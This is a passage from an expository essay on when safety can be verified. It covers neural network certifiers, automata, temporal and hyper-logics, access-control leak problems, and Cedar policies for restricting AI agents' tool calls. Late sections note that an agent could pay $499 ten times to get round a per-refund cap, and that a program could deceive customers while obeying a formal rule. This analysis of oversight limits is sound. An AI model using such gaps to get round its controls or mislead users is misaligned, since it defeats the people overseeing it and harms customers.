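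Such a check would have been easy. Each hidden neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so solving at most 529 small linear programs would give its exact minimum over the square. A sound, complete and tractable certifier exists for all networks with two inputs and one hidden layer, because the number of pieces grows only with the square of the number of neurons.

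The results do not illustrate the statistical barrier either. Bound propagation works from the weights and covers every input in a box at once, so its failure cannot be due to testing too few inputs. It failed because the bounds became too loose as the boxes grew, and cutting the square into smaller boxes would have tightened them.

### Does a fixed horizon make safety cheap to check?

Nayebi proposes a fixed horizon as a "decidable island" among undecidable safety questions. Proposition 5 defines an agent and its environment as safe if the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero, where H is at most polynomial in the length of their description. It states that a randomised algorithm can decide this in polynomial time, with a small chance of error in each case.

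An algorithm of the kind Nayebi describes almost certainly does not exist. For any 3-SAT puzzle, we can write an agent that tosses a coin to choose "true" or "false" for each variable, commits a violation if its choices solve the puzzle, and otherwise does nothing. Its probability of a violation is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The algorithm would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle in randomised polynomial time, which hardly any complexity theorist believes is possible.

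Sampling cannot show that the probability of a violation is zero, because the probability may be positive but tiny. Suppose an agent guesses randomly at a puzzle with 100 binary variables and one solution, and commits a violation only if it guesses correctly. It will commit a violation on average once in 2¹⁰⁰ runs, or about 10³⁰. A tester who had run it a billion times a second since the Big Bang would have had about a 0.03% chance of seeing a violation.

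In the proof in Nayebi's appendix, the verifier runs the agent many times and averages the results, counting each violation as 1 and each clean run as 0. It outputs "safe" if the average is below 1/4. Given enough runs, an agent that commits a violation one time in ten will have an average close to 0.1 and pass, although it is unsafe by the proposition's definition. The proof guarantees only that the average is probably within 1/2 of the true probability of a violation, which is too imprecise to distinguish agents that never fail from those that fail half the time.

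The result would hold with the extra assumption that the probability of a violation is either zero or at least some known number g, where 1/g is polynomial. About 3/g clean runs would then be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the probability is zero, and this would take polynomial time. The proposition does not include this assumption, and knowing the minimum transition probability would not provide a useful value of g. In the 3-SAT agent, each outcome of a toss has probability one half, but any particular sequence of a hundred tosses has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

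The verifier also adds random noise to every result to protect privacy, which makes rare violations much harder to detect. At the weakest privacy setting that the proposition allows, the noise is larger than the difference between a violation and a clean run. Distinguishing a violation rate of zero from a rate of one in a thousand then takes about 20 million runs, compared with 3,000 without noise.

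As Nayebi says, a fixed horizon makes safety decidable. A certifier with a full description of the system can try every sequence of coin tosses and get an exact answer, though this may take exponential time. Sampling is fast but gives only an estimate, and no known method is both exact and fast in every case.

### What reading the weights changes

The table shows what a certifier can achieve with different kinds of access. A "black-box" certifier can only watch runs, while a "white-box" certifier has a complete description of both the learned system and its environment.

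| Access | Fixed horizon | Unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, with no other knowledge | An upper limit on the probability of failure, which is never zero | No useful limit |
| Black-box, with finitely many recognisable states and a known minimum transition probability | The same | An estimate with a stated confidence |
| White-box, finitely many states, no outside inputs | Exact probability | Exact probability |
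| White-box, finitely many states, inputs from an attacker who cannot see the state | Decidable, but can be very slow | Undecidable |
| White-box, environment can run any program | Decidable by simulation | Undecidable |

When a certifier has only black-box access to a system, the statistical limit applies before undecidability does. A faster computer can run more simulated tests, but no amount of computing power can show what the system would do in a situation that has never come up. Even a certifier that could solve the halting problem couldn't apply that ability without a description of the system.

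With white-box access, the certifier has nothing to estimate, so what it can achieve depends on computation. The obstacle is the time required when a feed-forward network is used once, and undecidability when a system runs indefinitely among arbitrary programs. More tests may still find a crash, but they cannot substitute for a proof when none exists.

A developer often has white-box access to the network but only black-box access to the world around it. Anyone can read the cart's single neuron and prove that the cart never hits a still obstacle. Whether the cart is safe then depends on whether the obstacle will stay still, which depends on p, and p does not appear in the network's weights.

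## How does restricting the environment make safety decidable?

Nobody can predict the obstacle's behavior from the cart's weights, but an engineer can specify what the obstacle is allowed to do and certify the cart only for environments that meet that specification. If the specification is narrow enough, an algorithm can always correctly decide whether the cart is safe in those environments.

### The cart in narrower environments

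The cart still moves v = min(2, 0.5d) metres a second and starts 10 metres from the obstacle. Suppose the obstacle approaches by exactly 0.5 metres every second. The distances after each second are 7.5, 5, 2.5, 0.75 and −0.125 metres, so a no-crash certificate is true for four seconds but false for five.

This environment class has only one member. In a larger class, the obstacle may move any distance from 0 to 0.5 metres each second. No certifier could simulate all of the infinitely many possible runs, but it needs to check only the worst one, in which the obstacle always moves the full 0.5 metres. This run is the worst because being closer to the obstacle now never leaves the cart farther from it after its next move. The five distances above are therefore enough to certify the whole class. The four-second certificate holds even for the obstacle that waits for a program to stop, whatever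 the program is.

Now add an interlock, a device that lets the obstacle move only in seconds that begin with d above 3. Three cases cover every positive distance:

- If d is more than 4, the cart moves 2 metres and the obstacle at most 0.5, so the new distance is more than 1.5.
- If d is more than 3 but at most 4, the new distance is at least 0.5d − 0.5, which is more than 1.
- If d is 3 or less, the obstacle stays still and the new distance is 0.5d, which is more than 0.

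So d > 0 is an invariant and the cart never crashes. Each case is a linear inequality, which a program can check. The same argument works for any obstacle that moves at up to 1.5 metres a second.

A program may still control the obstacle when it is more than 3 metres away, but the certifier no longer needs to know whether that program will stop, because the cart is safe either way.

| What the obstacle may do | Verdict | What the description excludes |
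|---|---|---|
| Move exactly 0.5 metres every second | Safe for four seconds, crashes in the fifth | Every other movement |
| Move 0 to 0.5 metres every second | Safe for four seconds, may crash in the fifth | Faster obstacles |
| The same, but only while d is more than 3 | Safe forever | Faster obstacles, and any movement at close range |
| Stay still until a given program stops, then move 0.5 metres every second | No algorithm is right for every program | Movement that does not depend on the program |

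The interlock gives the strongest guarantee by excluding the most dangerous behaviour. It rules out a person stumbling towards the cart from 2 metres away, and also an obstacle creeping forward at one centimetre a second. The four-second certificate allows both, but it covers too short a time to be much use to anyone who wants to run the cart all day.

### Models with finitely many states

If a model has finitely many states, a certifier can mark the starting state, then every state one step away, and continue until no new states appear. The model is safe if none of the marked states is a crash. Bollig gives a running time proportional to the number of states and transitions for a closely related search, which looks for a run that visits chosen states infinitely often.

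The interlocked cart can be at infinitely many distances, but a model with ten states is enough to prove it safe. Each state is a one-metre interval of the distances up to 10 metres, including its upper end but not its lower end. From any distance between 3 and 4 metres, the cart's next distance is between 1 and 2 metres. From the lowest interval, it can only stay there. Checking all ten intervals this way shows that none leads to a crash.

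A coarser model can make the certifier report a possible crash that can't happen. Suppose the certifier uses only two intervals, 0 to 4 metres and 4 to 10 metres. The lower interval no longer shows whether d is above 3, so the certifier has to assume that the obstacle might move at any distance in that interval. The next distance could then be anything from −0.5 to 2, so the certifier reports a possible crash.

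Both are *conservative* models, which allow everything the real system can do and possibly more. A certifier that relies on one is sound, but it may reject a safe system. Splitting the lower interval at 3 metres removes this false alarm, but finer models have more states. Ten independent carts with ten intervals each have 10 billion combinations.

### Clocks and stopwatches

Many safety rules depend on timing, and time is continuous. *A theory of timed automata* (Alur and Dill, 1994) added clocks to finite-state models. Each clock holds a real number that rises at a constant rate. A step of the model can reset a clock to zero, and a condition on a step can compare a clock with a constant. An engineer could use a clock to state that the obstacle waits between 3 and 5 seconds before each move.

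A *timed automaton*, as these models are called, has infinitely many states because its clocks can show any real number, but most differences between clock readings don't affect its behavior. If the conditions use only whole numbers up to 5, an automaton with one clock behaves the same way whether the clock shows 2.3 or 2.7, and whether it shows 6 or 600. The clock therefore has only 12 distinct situations: the six whole numbers from 0 to 5, the five gaps between them, and everything above 5. With several clocks, the order of their fractional parts also matters, because it determines which clock reaches a whole number next, but the number of situations is still finite. Alur and Dill used this to prove that an algorithm can decide whether a timed automaton has any run of a specified kind, such as one that ends in a crash. The algorithm needs only a polynomial amount of memory.

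A clock can measure how long the obstacle has waited but not how far away it is, since the distance changes at varying rates. *Hybrid automata* allow such quantities. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, give the example of a water tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres a second or rises by 1 to 3, depending on a valve. They proved that reachability, the question of whether a system can ever get into a given set of states, is decidable for models of this kind under two restrictions:

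- The model never compares two quantities that follow different rate limits.
- Whenever a quantity's rate limits change, the model resets its value.

The second restriction is severe. It excludes an ordinary model of a water tank, because the water in a real tank doesn't jump to a new level when someone turns the valve.

Dropping either restriction makes reachability undecidable. It is undecidable even for timed automata with one stopwatch, a clock that the model can pause. The proof uses machines with two counters, which can run any program just by adding one to a counter, subtracting one, or testing for zero. A model can store the number n as a time of 1/2ⁿ seconds. If a stopwatch runs for that long twice, with a pause in between, it shows 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ seconds, which represents n − 1. Like a recurrent network, the model can hold unlimited information in one perfectly precise number.

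Although safety is undecidable for these models, *Hybrid Automata*, by Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, offers two procedures for checking it, though they may run forever. Henzinger and colleagues showed that existing procedures of this type always stop on models that obey both restrictions.

### Neural networks in a loop

None of these models contains a neural network. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) studies networks that repeatedly observe an environment and act on it. The environment may have more than one possible next state at each step. For example, an obstacle may move anywhere from 0 to 0.5 metres. The paper assumes that linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or" can describe both the networks and the environment. ReLU networks, including recurrent ones, meet this assumption.

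Safety is then decidable for any fixed number of steps. The certifier writes one copy of the inequalities for each step and links each copy to the next. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, those variables are the 0s and 1s that record whether each ReLU is off or on.

Verification time rises quickly with the number of steps. In one experiment, a recurrent network landed a simulated spacecraft in the wind. Checking whether the craft could be tilted by 6 degrees or more after a given number of steps took 0.1 seconds for two steps, 50 seconds for five and 396 seconds for ten. An older method took 8,649 seconds for five steps and exceeded the 10,000-second limit at six.

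The problem is undecidable over unlimited time. Hosseini and colleagues prove this using a recurrent network that can run any program, in an environment that only returns the network's last output to it. They also found an error in an earlier proof by Akintunde and colleagues for networks without memory. That proof used ReLUs to build a function with a jump, but combining ReLUs can only produce continuous functions.

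A recurrent network can store a program's memory as base-4 numbers, using arithmetic that needs only continuous operations. The environment can hold these numbers instead. A feed-forward network can then read them, carry out one step of the program and write the results back. So even a network that is easy to describe and has no memory can be part of an undecidable problem if its environment can store real numbers with unlimited precision.

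A certifier can nevertheless search for a proof in each case. One method that Hosseini and colleagues tested starts with all possible initial states and adds the states that the system can reach in one step, then two, and so on. If a step adds nothing new, the collection is an invariant. They tried this on recurrent networks that balance a pole on a moving cart. For one network with two layers of 16 neurons, the program took at most 12 seconds to prove that the pole would stay up forever. For another with a single layer of 32 neurons, it did not finish two of the four questions within the 10,000-second limit. These proofs apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the pole's physics, because the exact equations contain sines and cosines.

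Conservative calculations are faster, but their errors can build up over time. Hosseini and colleagues describe a small recurrent network whose output is always 0. Bound propagation puts the output between 0 and 1 after one step, between 0 and 2 after two, and between 0 and 3 after three. It can therefore prove the specification that the output never exceeds 2 for two steps but not for three, while the exact method proves it for all three.

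### Tolerating a small error

Models of vehicles usually need sines and cosines to describe movement at an angle. No algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and sines. In *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) showed that an algorithm can still give useful answers if it is allowed a small error, whose size the user chooses.

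One algorithm takes a statement whose variables all have fixed ranges, together with a positive number δ. It always stops with one of two answers. "True" means that the statement is true. "δ-false" means that the statement becomes false if every inequality in it is made stricter by δ.

For example, the statement might be that the cart stays more than 0 metres from the obstacle for four seconds, when the obstacle can move up to s metres each second. With δ = 0.1, the stricter statement is that the cart stays more than 0.1 metres away. For any s up to 1, the smallest possible distance is 2 − 2.5s metres.

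| Obstacle's top speed (metres a second) | Smallest distance (metres) | Is the cart safe? | Answers that the definition allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | Yes | "True" |
| 0.79 | 0.025 | Yes | "True" or "δ-false" |
| 0.81 | −0.025 | No | "δ-false" |

The overlap in the second row makes the problem decidable. A computer can calculate the smallest distance as accurately as the user likes, but for many formulas it can't confirm that a number is exactly zero, because the next digit might not be zero. The algorithm avoids having to check this. It calculates the distance to within a quarter of δ (here 0.025) and compares the result with half of δ (0.05). If the result is at least 0.05, the true distance is more than 0.025, so the cart is safe. Otherwise the true distance is less than 0.075, so the stricter statement is false.

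A certifier that passes a system only when the answer is "true" is sound and always terminates. It may reject a safe system, as it does when the obstacle's top speed is 0.79, but only if the safety margin is at most δ. Many engineers would not want to approve a cart that stops 2.5 centimetres from a collision, and those who would can choose a smaller δ.

Gao and colleagues also showed that the relaxed problem is NP-complete if the statement asks whether suitable values exist and uses functions such as sines and exponentials. The problem is PSPACE-complete if the statement includes well-behaved differential equations. Some problems become undecidable again if either the error tolerance or the fixed ranges are removed.

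Each statement has a fixed length, so it can describe only a fixed number of steps. The method can still support a claim about unlimited time if someone supplies an invariant, because checking an invariant involves only one step. The solver dReal implements the theory and, according to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), produces proofs that a separate program can check.

### Separating the network from the physics

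*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) divides the safety proof into two parts. Differential dynamic logic is a language for proving properties of programs that interact with continuous motion, such as one that adjusts a car's acceleration.

The first part of the proof concerns a *control envelope*, a rule that defines which actions are allowed in each state without choosing between them. Someone proves, usually with the help of software, that any controller that obeys the envelope will be safe forever. This part doesn't involve the network. For the cart and a still obstacle, the envelope could be "move less than d metres", because obeying it keeps d above zero.

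The second part checks that the network always outputs an allowed action when the invariant holds. For the cart, it checks that min(2, 0.5d) is less than d for every positive d. This check covers only a single evaluation of the network, but together with the first part it proves that the system stays safe indefinitely. If engineers retrain the network, they need to repeat only the second part.

The second part is decidable for ReLU networks when polynomial formulas describe the envelope and the invariant. The first part is now the difficult one, because someone has to find an envelope and prove it safe. Teuber and colleagues reuse envelopes from earlier research on control systems. An envelope can also be stricter than necessary. For example, "Move at most 0.4d metres" is a safe rule for the cart, but the cart breaks it at close range, so it would fail the check despite being safe.

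The envelope also depends on assumptions about the environment. In one example, a car adjusts its speed to avoid hitting the car in front, which is assumed to drive at a constant speed. The proof therefore doesn't cover what happens if the driver in front brakes.

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks that tell pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They examined eight networks, each with 270 ReLU neurons and each used after a different previous advisory. They defined a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They assumed that the other aircraft was flying level, and they did not analyze advice that there was no conflict.

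Two of the eight networks were safe for unlimited time, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples each. In one case, a network's advice to the pilot changed from climbing at 1,500 feet a minute or more to descending equally fast, and a near collision followed six seconds later.

One of the two safe networks would have failed a more conservative check. The tool first approximates curved boundaries with straight lines, which produced false counterexamples for this network. Only an exact follow-up check of each suspicious region showed that the network was safe.

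The restriction to level flight matters even more. Teuber and colleagues had proved two networks safe for intruders that stay at one altitude. When they allowed the intruder to climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for both networks.

### The aircraft networks in flight

ACAS Xu is a related system that tells unmanned aircraft to turn left or right. Its rules originally filled a very large table. Researchers trained the 45 networks in the verification contest to replace an early version of that table, and the networks take up about a thousandth of the space.

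Most research on these networks, like the contest, has checked their outputs one at a time, which is now routine. A typical property requires a network to order a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. But a network can meet this requirement and still cause a collision if the turn comes too late or the next advisory reverses it.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whole encounters under assumptions that favoured the system: the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory immediately. They counted a collision if the two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

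Bak and Tran made the problem finite by rounding. Before each use of a network, their modified system rounds the positions, speeds and headings, at first to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet a second and 1.5 degrees. They then divided the possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups and worked backwards from each. A program calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks to see which of those positions would lead to a collision in the group. It repeated this until no earlier positions remained, which meant that the collisions in that group were impossible, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, too far for the system to be active.

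The program usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one encounter, a faster intruder was coming up from behind. The aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path, but the system turned it back.

Random testing finds some of these failures and misses others. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters under the same assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch produced 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most batches had none. In 150 million simulations with different starting altitudes, no aircraft that collided was flying faster than 343 feet a second. Bak and Tran found a collision at 964.1 feet a second by working backwards.

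The researchers then restricted the environment to make a proof possible. Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so they required the aircraft to fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second. With finer rounding, the program checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no possible collision. Extending the range down to 950 feet a second brought collisions back, including the one at 964.1 feet a second. The system is supposed to work from 100 to 1,200 feet a second, so the proof covers less than a fifth of the intended speed range.

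Fixing both speeds made the problem much easier. With the aircraft at 200 feet a second and the intruder at 185, the program proved all 38,400 groups safe in about a minute. An earlier study took 227 hours of processor time to analyse smaller networks at the same two speeds.

Bak and Tran point out that proving the rounded system safe does not prove the original safe, since the networks might give different advice when the inputs are not rounded. Engineers who want to rely on the proof have to build the rounding into the aircraft. Rounding usually makes the controller slightly worse, but it lets a certifier check networks of any size or type, because the certifier only has to run them.

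## How much can a safety rule say and still be checkable?

Limiting how the obstacle could move made the cart's safety decidable, but the rule was also very simple, requiring only that d stay above zero. A richer rule can make safety undecidable again, even if the system and its environment have only finitely many states.

An online shop might use a program with finitely many states to handle refunds. The simplest kind of rule limits the output for a single input, such as "if a request is for more than $500, the output is not 'pay'". The rules for the aircraft networks have this form. A rule of this form cannot express "the program pays nothing until a manager approves", because the right response to the same request depends on whether a manager has already approved.

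### Rules about time

Linear temporal logic (LTL), the language of "always" and "eventually", can express the approval rule as

(not pay) W approve,

where W, or "weak until", means that the left side holds until the right side does, or forever if the right side never does.

Under the formula "(not pay) W approve", one approval permits every later payment. To require a fresh approval each time, the shop has to add that the formula holds again from the step after every payment.

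To check the original formula, a certifier can track whether the program is waiting for approval, has approval, or has broken the rule. If the program has a million states, there are at most 3 million combinations to explore. Longer formulas may need exponentially more tracking states. *A traditional tree-style tableau for LTL* (2016) cites an algorithm whose running time is exponential in the length of the formula but only linear in the size of the system. This is practical for engineers because their rules are usually much smaller than their systems.

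A rule can also be checked for consistency, meaning that at least one possible run satisfies it. Suppose the shop also requires the program to pay at least one refund, and then bans managers from approving anything. No program can satisfy all three rules, so checking a particular program against them is pointless. *Model checking* (2019) mentions using consistency as a sanity check in this way. For LTL, checking a system and checking consistency are both PSPACE-complete, but in richer languages one can be much harder than the other.

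### Rules that compare runs

The shop also wants to keep customers' data private, so that Ann cannot learn from the program whether Bob is in debt. No LTL formula can express this requirement, as two small programs illustrate. The first tosses a coin to decide whether to show Ann a voucher, and the second shows her one exactly when Bob is in debt.

| Bob | Ann sees | Possible in the coin program? | Possible in the leaking program? |
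|---|---|---|---|
| In debt | Voucher | Yes | Yes |
| In debt | No voucher | Yes | No |
| Not in debt | Voucher | Yes | No |
| Not in debt | No voucher | Yes | Yes |

A program satisfies an LTL formula if each of its runs does. Every run of the leaking program is also a run of the coin program, so the leaking program satisfies every LTL formula that the coin program satisfies.

*HyperLTL* extends LTL with the phrases "for every run" and "there is a run". Finkbeiner (2025) surveys it in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* and gives several ways to define privacy. One of them, *noninference*, would require that for every run there is another run in which Bob has no debt and Ann sees the same things. The coin program satisfies this, but the leaking program does not, because Ann never sees a voucher when Bob has no debt.

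Noninference depends only on which runs are possible. It would also pass a program that shows the voucher 99% of the time when Bob is in debt and 1% of the time otherwise, even though seeing a voucher would then give Ann strong evidence that Bob is in debt.

A stricter rule requires that any two runs with the same inputs from Ann show her the same outputs. This rejects even the coin program, but it is easier to check. Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah (2019) point out in *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* that a certifier can reduce rules of this kind to ordinary ones by running copies of the system side by side. Two copies of a program with 1,000 states have a million combined states, and the certifier looks for one where Ann's inputs have matched so far but the outputs she sees differ.

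For any finite system, an algorithm can decide whether the system obeys a HyperLTL rule. The difficulty depends on how often the rule switches between "for every run" and "there is a run". With no switch, as in the strict rule, checking takes time polynomial in the size of the system. With one switch, as in noninference, the problem is PSPACE-complete in that size, and Finkbeiner reports that each further switch adds another exponential to the complexity.

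Consistency is harder, because a certifier has to consider every possible collection of runs, including infinite ones. For any computer program, we can write a HyperLTL rule in which each run spells out one snapshot of the program's memory. The rule requires that:

- some run shows the starting snapshot;
- for every run, there is a run that shows the next snapshot;
- no run shows that the program has stopped.

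Some collection of runs satisfies this rule exactly when the program never stops, so deciding whether such a rule is consistent would solve the halting problem. Fortin, Kuijer and colleagues (2023) proved in *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL\* is Even Harder* that the general problem lies above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, so even an oracle for the halting problem would not be enough to decide it.

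An algorithm can always decide whether a rule is consistent if the rule uses only "for every run" or only "there is a run", or if every "there is a run" comes before every "for every run". *Deciding Hyperproperties* (2016) shows that consistency becomes undecidable when rules can use the opposite order, as noninference does.

### Rules that count

The shop might also require that refunds never outnumber returned items. Decker and Pirogov (2019) give a rule of the same form, that acknowledgements never exceed requests, in *Flat Model Checking for Counting LTL Using Quantifier-Free Presburger Arithmetic*.

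LTL cannot express a rule that requires a separate return for each refund, because a certifier can check any LTL formula using a fixed number of tracking states. The number of returns has no limit, so two different totals, say 5 and 8, must lead to the same state. The certifier would then have to accept eight refunds in both cases or reject them in both, although they are acceptable only after eight returns.

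This rule is still easy to check on a finite system. If each return counts as +1 and each refund as −1, a standard shortest-path algorithm can determine whether the total ever drops below zero. Checking becomes difficult when a language allows every rule of this kind.

A language that can compare counts can describe two-counter machines, which can run any program. A counter's value is the number of times it has gone up minus the number of times it has gone down, so it is zero when those numbers are equal. For any program, we can therefore write a rule that forbids only correct records of the program running until it stops. A trivial system that can produce every sequence of events then breaks the rule if and only if the program stops.

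In *Counting LTL*, Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet (2010) gave decision procedures for a language with simpler counting rules, such as "at most three refunds between two approvals". These rules only abbreviate longer LTL formulas, since the certifier never has to count past a fixed number. They are harder to check than ordinary LTL formulas of the same length, however, and *Model-checking Counting Temporal Logics on Flat Structures* (2017) gives the complexity of checking a system against them as EXPSPACE-complete.

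Decker and Pirogov keep the full language but restrict the search. Their program looks for violations only among runs that repeat one loop any number of times, then another, and so on, with a limit on the total length of the pattern. It can find a violation with 1,000 returns followed by 1,001 refunds without exploring each of the 2,001 steps. But outside special cases, failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists.

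| Language | Example | Does a given finite system obey the rule? | Is the rule consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | No payment until a manager approves | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| HyperLTL, "for every run" only | The same inputs from Ann always give the same outputs | Decidable, in polynomial time for a fixed rule | PSPACE-complete |
| HyperLTL, "for every run there is a run" | Ann could have seen the same things if Bob had no debt | Decidable, PSPACE-complete for a fixed rule | Undecidable |
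| LTL, counts compared with fixed numbers | At most three refunds between two approvals | EXPSPACE-complete | Decidable |
| LTL, counts compared with each other | Refunds never outnumber returns | Undecidable for the language as a whole | Undecidable for the language as a whole |

### Can a permission ever leak?

Access control determines who may do what in a computer system. Its rules can change as people use the system, for example when the owner of a file lets someone else read it. An administrator may therefore want to know whether the wrong person could ever get a permission.

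Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied this question in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They represent permissions as a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to that object. A policy is a finite set of commands. A command can check that certain rights are present and then make a fixed list of changes, which can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects or objects. For example, if Sam owns a file, one command lets Sam give Joe the right to read it.

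Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every policy and starting table, whether some sequence of commands leaks a given right, meaning that it adds the right to a cell that lacked it. This is true even though the commands contain no loops or arithmetic and cannot check that a right is absent.

The proof uses the table to represent the tape of a Turing machine. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol on its square. The subject at the machine's current position also has a right that records the machine's state.

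Suppose that when the machine is in state q and reads X, it writes Y, moves left and enters state p. The matching command works on two neighbouring subjects, s and s′:

1. It checks that s owns s′, and that s′ has the rights q and X to itself.
2. It deletes q and X from s′.
3. It gives s′ the right Y and gives s the right p.

If the machine moves past the end of the tape used so far, another command creates a new subject. At most one command applies at any time, so the table follows the machine step by step. The right that represents the machine's final state appears exactly when the machine stops. Anyone who could always predict whether a right will leak could therefore solve the halting problem.

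Some restrictions make the problem decidable. It is PSPACE-complete if no command can create anything, and NP-complete if each command makes only one change and the commands are part of the input. Harrison and colleagues did not consider the one-change restriction very realistic, because even creating a file normally takes two changes, one to add the file and one to record its owner.

They also stressed that their theorem does not rule out proving a particular policy safe. They hoped researchers would find a large, useful class of policies for which the leak question is decidable, but they had not found one themselves.

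### What Cedar gives up

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) describe how they limited the language so that software could analyse its policies. Each policy permits or forbids certain requests, depending on who is making the request, what action they want to take and what it would act on. A request succeeds only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it.

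A Cedar policy cannot change anything. It can't create a user or pass on a right, so it can't build a tape as the 1976 commands do. Cedar also has no general loops. Policies can add and compare numbers, but they can multiply only by a constant. They can match text using simple wildcards, and they can search only for membership of a set or group.

These limits let a program translate policies into formulas that a solver can decide. Suppose an administrator rewrites some policies and wants to know whether the new version allows the same requests as the old one. The program generates a formula describing a request that one version allows and the other refuses. The versions are equivalent unless such a request exists, in which case the solver finds one and the administrator gets it as a counterexample. In tests on three sample applications, translating and solving took 75 milliseconds on average.

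Teams in Cedar can belong to other teams, but no team may contain itself, even indirectly. Cutler and colleagues add this condition only for the users, teams and other items that the policies mention, because a "for all" formula covering every possible team would make the encoding undecidable. The narrower condition is enough because a policy cannot access any other items.

Rego, a rival language, has recursive rules and can express more. But it is based on the database language Datalog, and no algorithm can decide whether any two Datalog programs are equivalent.

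Cedar's analysis covers any single request, whatever valid data the application holds. It does not track how that data changes between requests, so it does not answer the 1976 question. If a document's owner gives a team read access and someone later adds an outsider to the team, the outsider can read the document. An administrator who wants to rule this out has to analyse the application as well as its policies.

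### Limiting AI agents

AWS now offers a service that uses Cedar to restrict AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or a payment system. The service has been generally available since 3 March (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each tool call against the Cedar policies and blocks any call they do not permit. This avoids having to verify the language model, because the gateway applies the same policies whatever the model does. The guarantee covers only calls that go through the gateway.

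AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives examples of mistakes the analysis can find. One policy permits a refund only if the customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum, so it never permits anything. In another example, one policy permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, but a second forbids them refunds under $500, so the first has no effect.

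The analysis can also show when a change has an unexpected effect. In one example, an administrator adds a condition to an exception in a discount policy. The exception then applies less often, so the policy allows discounts on 73 limited-edition items that it previously refused, even though the added condition seems to make the policy stricter.

A Cedar policy can cap each refund at $500, but it has no record of earlier refunds. An agent could therefore pay $499 ten times unless the application keeps a running total and includes it in each request.

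Policies with built-in counters could handle this directly, but they are harder to analyse. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) asks whether there is any sequence of actions that a given policy for a tool-using agent would block. This is undecidable if policies can use two counters that go up and down and can test whether each is zero. As with the counting rules, such a policy can run any program and block an action only if the program stops.

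Ray also proves that the question is in PSPACE for a more limited language. Its counters only go up, and a policy can compare them with fixed numbers but not with each other. The language can still express a cap on total payments to each recipient, a quota on actions, or a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access.

The restriction works because a counter no longer needs to grow without limit. If the cap is $500, the analysis can treat every total above $500 as "over the cap", which leaves only 502 cases in whole dollars. It can also check each recipient separately, since a payment to one does not affect another's total. If policies could compare counters, the problem would become undecidable again, even with counters that only go up.

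A gateway can still easily enforce such a policy as the agent runs, by updating two counters and checking the next action. But no algorithm can always determine in advance whether the policy will ever block anything.

### When the rule is not what people meant

A certifier checks the rule as written, which may differ from what the rule's author wanted. If an administrator means to cap refunds at $500 but types $5,000, the policy is still consistent, so Cedar's analysis would not reject it. AWS lets administrators describe a policy in English, which a language model translates into Cedar. The analysis catches some translation errors, but it cannot confirm that the result matches what the administrator intended.

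The 1976 definition counts a leak whenever a command adds a right to a cell that lacked it immediately beforehand. If Sam takes away Joe's right to read a file and later restores it, that is a leak, although Joe has gained nothing new. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, argue that Harrison and colleagues probably meant a right that was missing at the start. They also found that the original proof for policies with one change per command was wrong because it ignored deletions, and they repaired it. The leak question is undecidable in general under both definitions, but the same policy can be safe under one and unsafe under the other.

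Those definitions at least concern a table of permissions, which a computer can read, but "Do not deceive customers" has no agreed formal statement. The shop could replace it with a rule that the program never states a refund amount different from the one in the database. A certifier could check that, but the rule would cover only one kind of deception. The program could still mislead a customer by truthfully saying that most people choose a voucher and leaving out that the customer is entitled to cash. The program could also break the rule without deceiving anyone, by giving the correct amount when the database is wrong.

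A fuller definition would probably have to cover what the customer believes and whether the program is trying to create a false belief. A formal model of the refund system contains requests, payments and messages, but no variable for either of these. The shop can add another checkable rule in LTL, such as "the program does not offer a voucher until it has mentioned cash". The program could still satisfy that rule by mentioning cash in a sentence few customers would understand.

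## What happens when the real environment differs from the certified one?

A cart can crash even if its safety rule matches the author's intention exactly and the proof that it obeys the rule is correct. The proof shows only that the cart is safe if its environment belongs to a specified class, so the guarantee does not apply when an obstacle does something outside that class.

The interlocked cart never crashes as long as the obstacle stays still whenever the cart is within 3 metres, but the proof does not show that the interlock works. An engineer might test the interlock in 1,000 runs and see it hold every time. By the zero-failure bound, the interlock could still fail in up to 0.3% of runs, so the chance of a crash could also be that high.

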